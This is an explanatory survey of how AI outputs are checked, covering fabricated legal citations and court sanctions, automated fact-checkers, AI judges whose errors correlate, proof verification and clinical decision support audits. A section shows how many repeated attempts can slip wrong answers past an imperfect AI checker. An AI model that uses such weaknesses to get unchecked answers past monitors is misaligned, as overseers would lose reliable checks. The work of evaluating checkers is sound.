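If the AI tool invents 6.57% of its citations, as GPT-5.1 did, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fake in 20 citations is 1 − 0.9343²⁰, or about 74%. The check then saves about $1,860 and is clearly worthwhile. A lawyer who believes the tool invents only one citation in 1,000 would put the chance at 2% and the saving at $50, and would skip the check because they underestimated how often the tool is wrong.

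Now suppose the tool really does invent only one citation in 1,000. Skipping the check saves the lawyer money, but a fake citation also harms others. The client's case may suffer, the other side pays its lawyers to search for decisions that don't exist, and the judge loses time. If these losses come to $20,000, the check is worth about $450 to everyone combined and still costs $300. Better tools can therefore leave lawyers with too little reason to check even when checking is worthwhile overall.

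### Sanctions and court rules

Sanctions make the lawyer bear more of those losses. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. The largest amount Vaquill found for an American lawyer was $110,204, but the median was $3,000. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem promptly.

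Courts impose no financial penalty in most cases of invented citations. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) describes a crackdown, but its figures show that the share of American cases with monetary sanctions fell from 19% in 2025 (97 of 524) to 9% in 2026 up to late July (58 of 668). People representing themselves made up about 60% of the cases in both years, so a change in who was caught does not explain the drop.

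Judges in New York have avoided imposing large fines on people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). But in 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint because of fake citations and ordered them to pay costs.

Florida changed its rules instead of relying on judges' general powers. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing in the state on or after June 15, 2026 vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers people without lawyers, and the penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule also replaced local orders that made people disclose their use of AI. This seems sensible, because a disclosure does not show whether anyone checked the citations, and a fake case does the same harm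 whether a person or an AI invented it.

The signer must also declare that there are good grounds for the filing "to the best of the signer's knowledge". The new clause on citations lacks this qualification, so as written it does not excuse an honest mistake. But nobody has to submit evidence of a check, and the rule does not define "accurately cited". The phrase could mean only that the name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the argument.

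Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports another proposal, which would require people to attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. Most people would then have to find a case before citing it. But the lawyers in *Mata* attached copies of invented cases, so a court would still need to confirm where a copy came from.

### Automated checks and what they miss

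Liu and colleagues propose that courts automatically screen citations when or before a document is filed. To test the idea, they planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. Their benchmark has 1,300 excerpts and draws on legal statements written by AI as well. An agent based on GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web before giving a verdict.

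| Error | Share the agent caught | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | A database lookup |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% | A database lookup |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% | The text of the decision |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% | The text of the decision |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | The text with official page numbers |

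The agent did badly on page numbers because free databases often lack them. It also found more than ten errors in the original briefs, such as a volume number of 216 instead of 276.

The agent's value to a court also depends on how often it flags correct citations. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 citations are wrong, and that the agent catches 25 of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. A clerk would have to check about 74 citations instead of 1,000, and five errors would remain among the other 926. That would save a lot of work, provided nobody treated those 926 as verified.

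A simple lookup detects only the first two errors in the table. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds two more that a lookup misses. A filing may cite a real case that a later court overturned, which commercial databases can flag. It may also make an argument that harms the client, for example by conceding a point unnecessarily, and only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest models made both kinds of mistake.

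These errors matter more as looking up cases becomes routine and models invent fewer of them. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The audits of AI search tools found the same problem with links, some of which worked but did not support the claim.

### Labels that say a person has checked

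Readers who can't check an answer themselves may rely on someone who has. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a study of a first-year economics course at a British university where half of the syllabus came with AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides. A teaching assistant the students knew from tutorials compared these materials with the course documents and corrected them before release. The label read "AI-generated and academically verified" and named the assistant.

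Several of the 36 students who gave interviews or feedback said the label had persuaded them to use material they would otherwise have doubted. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Another said the label freed them to ask deeper questions instead of looking for mistakes. The name of a checker they didn't know might not have had the same effect.

Weaker students did better than expected on the half of the exam that the materials covered, compared with the other half and with the previous year. No group received the same materials unchecked, so the extra podcasts and quizzes could have produced the gain without the checking.

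Preparing and checking each week's materials took about 30 minutes, or 2.5 hours in total for a class of 85. The same work would have served 300 students. Each podcast lasted ten minutes, so listening to it once left the assistant at most 20 minutes for everything else. If the university produced ten times as much material in the same total time, each set would get three minutes, which is too little to hear the podcast.

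Dang and Nguyen warn that the same label may go on reassuring students after the checking has become superficial, or after a model update has introduced new kinds of error. Students who have stopped looking for mistakes would then be worse protected than if there were no label. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. A lawyer's signature on a filing carries the same risk if the lawyer assumes that a colleague has looked up the cases, and a similar record would show whether anyone did.

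## AI systems that check other AI systems' answers

A second AI system can read thousands of answers overnight, far more than a teaching assistant could. Developers already use AI systems to check facts, search papers for errors and grade mathematical proofs. Unlike the proof assistant Lean, these checkers can handle ordinary prose. But most of them are language models too, so they make mistakes, sometimes the same ones as the system they are checking.

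### How an automated fact-checker works

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) described a method that many fact-checking programs still follow. Suppose an answer states that a tram opened in 2019, cost $400 million and carries 30,000 people a day.

1. A language model splits the sentence into three claims, one for each fact.
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim in a trusted source.
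3. A model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
4. The program combines the verdicts. If the source supports two of the three claims, the answer scores 2/3.

Min and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. They also paid people to check some of the biographies, which cost about $4 each because a typical one contained 26 to 41 claims. By this count, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims that ChatGPT made at the time. The score gives a wrong middle name and an invented criminal conviction the same weight, and it does not account for omissions.

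The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but wrong verdicts can cancel out in a score. Suppose the source supports 60 of 100 claims, and a program rejects 10 of those 60 and accepts 10 of the other 40. Its score is the correct 60%, although 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. Such a program may be good enough for comparing models, but it is little use to a reader who wants to know whether the source supports a particular claim.

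Splitting the text into claims seems to cause few of the errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original text. One claim misstated the text, and 13 made no sense on their own, as "It cost $400 million" would if the reader didn't know what "it" was. Combining the verdicts on the claims can cause more errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a sentence as supported only if all its parts are. If a program recognises each true part 95% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts a true sentence with four parts only 81% of the time.

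SAFE, a checker from 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia and judges each claim from the short extracts in the search results. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE and several other checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries omit. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report.

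| Checker and model | Correct verdicts | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% | About 20% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% | About 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | About 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | About 20% |

About 61% of the claims had support, so a program that accepted everything would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE accepts few unsupported claims but rejects most supported ones, because a short extract rarely contains all of a complex claim. GPT-Researcher often accepts a source just because it is on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval does much better but costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

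How well an AI system checks a claim depends heavily on what its search finds. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the standard models scored 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, and web search helped moderately. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could copy it. The result shows that AI can recognise a claim that somebody has already checked, but it is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new one. Recognising checked claims is still useful because false claims often come back. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a fact-checking competition, lists the search for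 earlier fact-checks as a separate step.

### Searching published papers for errors

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 published papers on AI. One call to the model lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text, and a second call removes false alarms. The program flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and checking each paper cost less than $0.50. Most of the mistakes were minor, but in one paper an invalid step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

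The researchers reviewed 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Some false alarms came from unusual notation, and others from the software that converted the papers to text, which in one case dropped a square root sign and made a correct formula look wrong. The 83.2% figure may be slightly high because the researchers had built the checker themselves and chose only papers in which it had flagged something potentially serious.

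Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers to estimate how many errors the program misses. The program found 60% of them on average, with rates of 67% for mathematical errors and 54% for wrong cross-references. If a paper has five errors and the program has an independent 60% chance of finding each, it would find all five about 8% of the time.

When an AI checker flags a possible error in a paper, the flag is much more useful than a report of no errors, which gives the reader nothing to check. The flag identifies a place in the paper and gives a reason, so an expert can often confirm it quickly, for example by trying a counterexample.

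The program also proposed corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the corrections were right. That is 75.8% of the proposed corrections and 65% of all the confirmed mistakes. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 75.8% as the share of the mistakes.

### Judging mathematical proofs

A model that can solve a problem may still fail to find the error in someone else's solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked older models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions to school problems. GPT-4o found it 54% of the time, and 64% when it was also given a correct solution. A model trained specially for mathematics did worse with the correct solution (30%) than without it (45%).

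In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested newer models on much harder problems. Two frontier models and four smaller open ones judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems. People had already graded these proofs. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 77% to 88%, with the small models at most about 10 percentage points behind the frontier models. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

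Nearly all of the gap came from the small models accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty step and agreed with it. At other times they supplied a missing argument and then passed the proof, much as GPT-6 Astra repaired a flawed argument while translating it into Lean. Stricter instructions reduced these mistakes but led judges to reject many correct proofs. One strict set lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27 points.

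Naik and colleagues got better results by asking a small model for 12 verdicts under eight different sets of instructions. One set tells the model to check whether each theorem's conditions hold, and another whether the proof establishes what the problem required. The program accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. With this method, the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of flawed proofs in one collection, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low setting. Asking the same question 12 times worked less well because the answers tended to contain the same errors.

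The paper's conclusion that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs is too strong for a user who cares mainly about false acceptances, since GPT-5.2 on its high setting accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs in the same collection.

### What the judges are compared with

Someone who doubts a Lean proof can recheck it with their own version of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, because the kernel is simple enough to rewrite. An AI judge has no such component, and researchers usually measure its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of people, who also make mistakes.

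A checker can also show high agreement and still be useless. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI judge assessed whether descriptions were faithful and agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 items (97%). It had called every description faithful, so it accepted all three inaccurate ones. The same can happen with human checkers. Two people who checked 100 article summaries for DeVerna and colleagues agreed on 97 because one of them had marked every summary as faithful.

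Expert judgment is not a reliable standard either. Huang and colleagues hired specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in their own fields, and hid 143 test claims with known answers among them. The experts judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Because 120 of these claims contained planted errors, rejecting every one would have scored 84%.

Huang and colleagues then let AI checkers challenge the experts' verdicts. Whenever a checker disagreed, an expert compared the two sets of reasons and kept the better-supported verdict. This probably improved the answer key, but two of the three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, and the researchers then used that key to measure DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. If an expert had accepted a persuasive but wrong argument from DeepFact-Eval, the mistake would have raised its score.

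Naik and colleagues also relied on AI while developing their instructions. They report that one set of prompts identified 137 of 140 errors, but GPT-5 Mini had described the errors, and people inspected only 15 of the descriptions.

Researchers can test a checker on errors they planted themselves, so they know the right answer without asking another judge. This is only a partial solution, because a model's own errors may differ from the planted ones.

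### When judges share mistakes

An AI judge may check an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. If both systems make the same mistake, the judge accepts the wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time. Random choices would match 33% of the time, but people would probably also match more often than that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models received higher scores than they deserved, especially those from the same company as the judge.

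Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

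These three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 8 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64 items on average. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about five, so the second judge catches only about three of the first judge's eight mistakes. A majority vote of all three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone.

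Weaker models made different mistakes from the frontier models, and a mixed group of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. The group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges on one set of questions (91.5%), but it was the most accurate on another. Adding judges that make different mistakes helps only if they are accurate enough. A different design also does not guarantee different mistakes, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places.

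### Fifty attempts at the same question

Repeated attempts can defeat even a checker with a low false acceptance rate. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Suppose a system faces 100 questions that are too hard for it, and a checker accepts 2% of its wrong answers. If the system makes one attempt at each question, about two wrong answers pass. If it makes up to 50 attempts at each, about 64 pass, and the user sees only those. At the 5% false acceptance rate that GPT-5.2 achieved on proofs, about 92 would pass. Keeping the number to one would require a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 5,000. A sound checker accepts no wrong answers, however many attempts the system makes.

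A second checker with the same 2% rate would pass only about one of the 64 if its errors were independent of the first checker's. If the two checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would pass about 36 of the 64, or 57%.

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. Fifty versions of the same bad argument may all fail for the same reason, which would make the chance of a false acceptance lower than the 64% expected for independent attempts, unless the system learns from its rejections. Either way, a user who receives an accepted answer should ask how many attempts came before it.

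### How AI verdicts affect readers

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about films against the data behind it. The participants had an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table and a tool for drawing charts. The automatic checker was right 71% of the time and the participants 76% on the claims whose correct verdicts the researchers had decided in advance.

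The checker and the participants both did well on true claims and badly on misleading ones. In 29 cases with misleading claims, the checker was right in 12 and the participants in 15. Most of these mistakes were on a claim that took a true statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating, and concluded that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. The participants still rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average. The study had no comparison group without the AI tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped.

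Participants trusted a verdict more when several tools agreed, and a few compared the automatic checker with the chatbot instead of looking at the data. The checker and the chatbot both ran on GPT-4.1, so their agreement was weak evidence. One participant stopped using the checker for the rest of the session after one wrong verdict. Participants who found charts difficult had to rely more on AI tools that they trusted less.

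An earlier experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), measured how well people distinguished true from false headlines when deciding what to believe or share. Human fact-checks helped, but fact-checking information from an AI model made no significant difference on average. Wrong verdicts can do harm even when the average effect is not significant, and DeVerna and colleagues' later paper cites the experiment as evidence that inaccurate fact-checks can make people worse at judging headlines.

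*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares AI explanations with search results in experiments with 80 online workers. The workers relied too much on the AI when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues advise against substituting AI explanations for reading the sources, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### When an imperfect checker still helps

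A checker that often errs can still be valuable if it errs on different answers from the person or system it is checking. The best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' experts, who were right on 61% of the hidden test claims before they saw any AI verdicts. The first AI checker was right on 73%. After the experts weighed its reasons against their own, they were right on 80%.

The experts initially misjudged 39 of every 100 claims. The checker was right on 28 of these and changed the experts' minds on 22. It was also wrong on the other 11, and the experts corrected none of those. Of the 61 claims that the experts had judged correctly, the checker was wrong on 16 but misled them on only 3. If the experts' and the checker's errors had been unrelated, they would also have overlapped on about 11 claims.

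Two more rounds with stronger checkers raised the experts' score to 91%. Some of that gain may have come from looking again, since Selden and Selden's students also improved when they reread the same proofs. The experts also had advantages over most readers of an AI verdict, because they knew the subject, had already formed their own view, and were told to change a verdict only if the checker had the stronger evidence.

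## Clinical recommendations checked against guidelines, evidence and patient outcomes

Medical advice is hard to judge by one patient's outcome, because patients sometimes do badly after good advice and well after bad advice. A doctor can still check an AI system's recommendation against a treatment guideline and the studies the system cites. Researchers can also compare the health of large groups of patients whose doctors had the system with that of similar groups whose doctors did not.

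Suppose a 72-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which blood clots can form in the heart, travel to the brain and cause a stroke. She also has high blood pressure and diabetes. An AI system recommends an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, which makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely.

### Adding up the risk of stroke

Part of this decision is calculating a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which gives points for age, sex and several conditions linked to stroke. The European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* (Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues, 2024) adopted a version that leaves out sex, called CHA₂DS₂-VA.

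| Risk factor | Points available | Patient's CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Patient's CHA₂DS₂-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 1 from 65 to 74, 2 from 75 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or similar clot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease of the arteries | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | 1 | Not counted |
| **Total** | | **4** | **3** |

Under the European guideline, doctors should prescribe an anticoagulant at 2 points or more and consider one at 1 point. Medicom's *Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* reports that the advice for 2 points or more is class I, the strongest level. The patient has 3 points, so the AI system's recommendation agrees with the guideline. Anyone with access to her record can repeat this check in a minute.

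The check relies on the record being accurate. If the diabetes entry belonged to another patient, her score would fall to 2 and the recommendation would still hold. If the entry for high blood pressure were wrong too, her score would be 1 and the doctor would have to weigh the decision. If she did not have atrial fibrillation at all, the score would not apply, and the drug might put her at risk of bleeding with no benefit.

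The score also leaves out some reasons to treat. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, advises doctors to prescribe an anticoagulant, regardless of score, to patients with atrial fibrillation who also have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or cardiac amyloidosis, two diseases of the heart muscle. A program that approved "no anticoagulant" for every patient with 0 points would be unsound because it would accept a wrong answer for these patients.

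Bleeding risk is harder to assess by adding up points. MDCalc suggests considering the HAS-BLED bleeding score when a patient has 1 point, while Medicom reports that the guideline recommends against using bleeding scores to decide whether to start or stop treatment. A doctor can follow both by using HAS-BLED only to find risks they can reduce. But a program that checked an AI answer against one of these summaries might reject advice that agrees with the other.

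No score accounts for the patient's wishes. Someone who has had a serious bleed might reasonably accept a higher risk of stroke to avoid another bleed, and the arithmetic can't show that this choice is wrong.

### When guidelines change or differ

The European experts dropped sex from the score because it complicated decisions for doctors and patients, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. Doctors also lacked evidence on how the point should apply to transgender patients. The change makes no difference for the 72-year-old, who is above the threshold either way.

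The choice of score matters for a 67-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and no other risk factor, who has 2 points under the old score and 1 under the new one. A program that calculated the old score but applied the new threshold would recommend treatment, although the guideline only asks the doctor to consider it. The mistake would be easy to miss because the program would have added the points correctly and used a real threshold. A specification based on a guideline therefore has to name the edition as well as the rule.

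A check against guidelines also has to specify where they apply, because guidelines around the world differ in which score they use and how strongly they recommend treatment. For *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions with citations, about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but the answers fitted management guidelines better when the search came from the United States. The study is small, and the authors made its 80 ratings themselves.

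Even advice that follows the local guideline can be harmful. In 2024, Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinicians could click a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o comment on a patient's notes. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after about three years of training. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the tool.

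The panel found that 1,455 of the AI responses (99%) agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines. It also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%). Only 14 responses failed the guideline check, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones passed it. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs and missed diagnoses. A response can describe the standard treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have, or include one bad suggestion among several good ones.

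The panel's verdicts are uncertain. One reviewer flagged 10 of the 37 responses with major safety concerns, and many of the 37 turned out to be matters of judgment. Follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

### Citations in medical answers

An AI system can also support its recommendation by citing trials or guidelines. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that even a real source that supports the claim may not suit the user's situation or what they intend to do. For example, a trial might show that an anticoagulant prevents strokes but have excluded people with severe kidney disease. The citation would be accurate, but it would not show whether a patient with failing kidneys should take the drug.

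SourceCheckup tested medical answers by comparing models' statements with the sources they cited. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had searched for sources first. The audits of citation recall and precision in general search tools suggest the same.

*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 questions. It confirmed no invented references, although three abstracts had attribution errors. The rate of invented references on such questions is probably below 0.1% by the 3/n rule for random tests, though that limit would be higher if invented references tend to cluster in the same answers. OpenEvidence did much better than the general research agents whose links Rao and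 colleagues tested.

Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the references support the answers, so the more common kind of citation error could remain. The answers averaged 33 citations, which is too many to check during a short visit.

Other studies have compared the quality of the answers, and their results conflict. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that about two thirds of US physicians use OpenEvidence. It also describes a study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a similar tool, UpToDate Expert AI. The researchers tested the models and tools with exam questions, items from OpenAI's HealthBench and 100 real questions from physicians.

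iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's blog post, describes a later study that put OpenEvidence ahead, including on the quality of its sources and how easily readers could verify its answers. There, 149 physicians graded answers to 620 questions that users had put to OpenEvidence. The questions, the graders and the versions of the models all differed from those in the NYU study, so neither result refutes the other.

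The companies dispute the NYU study too. OpenEvidence's cofounder told Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that the study had an obvious contamination problem, meaning the general models might have seen test material in training. UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous standard for correct answers. Spichak (2026) also points to a bigger gap, the shortage of independent evidence on whether any of these tools improve patients' health.

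### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, whether a doctor can check a program's advice helps to decide how the government regulates the program. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and the makers of many devices need its permission before they can sell them. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

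- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

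A program that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a patient's record and ranks the possible treatments can qualify. Programs that detect atrial fibrillation in the heart trace or advise patients directly can't qualify.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the program's inputs, its method, the data behind the method and the results of any validation studies. The program should also point out missing information and show how it applied its logic to the patient. This is easy for a stroke score, because the program can list the points and name the guideline, but harder for a language model, because its written justification may leave out something that affected the recommendation.

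The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions from device regulation because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It also cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart problems can qualify for the exemption, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

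A program that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This makes sense for a patient who obviously needs treatment. However, the doctor sees no alternatives to compare and has to notice unaided if the program wrongly ruled any out.

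The FDA issued the new guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a revised version on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes on January 6 without asking for public comment. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The exemption depends on what the software is meant to make possible. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test whether users understand the program, but nobody has to show that doctors actually review the advice or catch its mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that people checked the citations of only about one ChatGPT answer in ten, so doctors may not review the advice either.

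### What clinicians do with good and bad advice

The Penda audit gives some evidence on whether clinicians catch the tool's mistakes. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Helpful advice fully or partly removed a risk from the clinician's original plan in 118 cases, or 22% of opportunities according to Agweyu and colleagues. In another 362 cases, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice. The share is about 25% (118 of 480) if we count only the visits where the tool gave such advice.

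Clinicians followed bad advice more than twice as often as good advice, but this gap may reflect inertia as much as trust in the AI. Most of the responses with major safety concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could follow these responses by keeping their plan, whereas following helpful advice meant changing it, often after they had explained it to the patient.

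To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly give clinicians correct or wrong advice on the same cases, so that any difference in their decisions would come from the advice. The audit looked back at ordinary visits and had no such comparison.

Researchers later ran a randomised trial of a newer version of AI Consult, which issued a red alert when it detected a serious problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts. They rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

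The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice that the experts had rated safe and appropriate, so clinicians probably erred most often by ignoring all or part of a good recommendation. They relied on the software too little more often than too much, whereas the FDA worries about overreliance. Although they could review and reject every alert, they did not make the right decision in most cases.

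American physicians have longer training and may do better, but they may not have more time. The median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes, which leaves little time to examine the basis of a recommendation.

### What one patient's outcome can show

Suppose an anticoagulant cuts the yearly risk of stroke for patients like the 72-year-old from 4% to 1.4%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 40 would have a stroke within a year without the drug and 14 with it. If she takes the drug and has no stroke, nobody can tell whether she is one of the 26 patients whose stroke it prevented or one of the 960 who would have had no stroke without it.

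If the doctor starts out thinking it equally likely that the drug works this well or has no effect, then by Bayes' rule a year without a stroke in her case raises the probability that it works from 50% to only 50.7%, which is 0.986 / (0.986 + 0.960). A stroke would lower it to about 26%. That is stronger evidence, but a doctor who stopped the drug because of one stroke would often be stopping a good treatment.

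A trial would need about 600 patients in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 1.4% at the usual level of statistical significance.

Testing an AI adviser takes far more patients than testing the drug, because the adviser changes the treatment of only a few. Suppose doctors already prescribe the anticoagulant to 90% of the patients who need it, and the AI system's advice leads them to treat half of the rest. The yearly stroke rate among all these patients then falls from 1.66% to 1.53%. A trial would need about 146,000 patients in each arm to have the same chance of detecting this drop.

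Individual stories are much easier to find. A clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart problem they would have missed "on any other day" without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child started on medication. The specialist's examination is a good check on that one piece of advice, but it doesn't show how often the tool raises false alarms or misses heart problems. Missed cases rarely reach a reporter because nobody notices them.

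### Fewer errors but no clear change in health

Penda and OpenAI reported their own study of the newer AI Consult in July 2025. This version ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal as the clinician typed. A red signal opened a message that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly selected half of the clinicians to get the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

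| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those treated without AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Most patients evidently recovered despite what the doctors had counted as errors.

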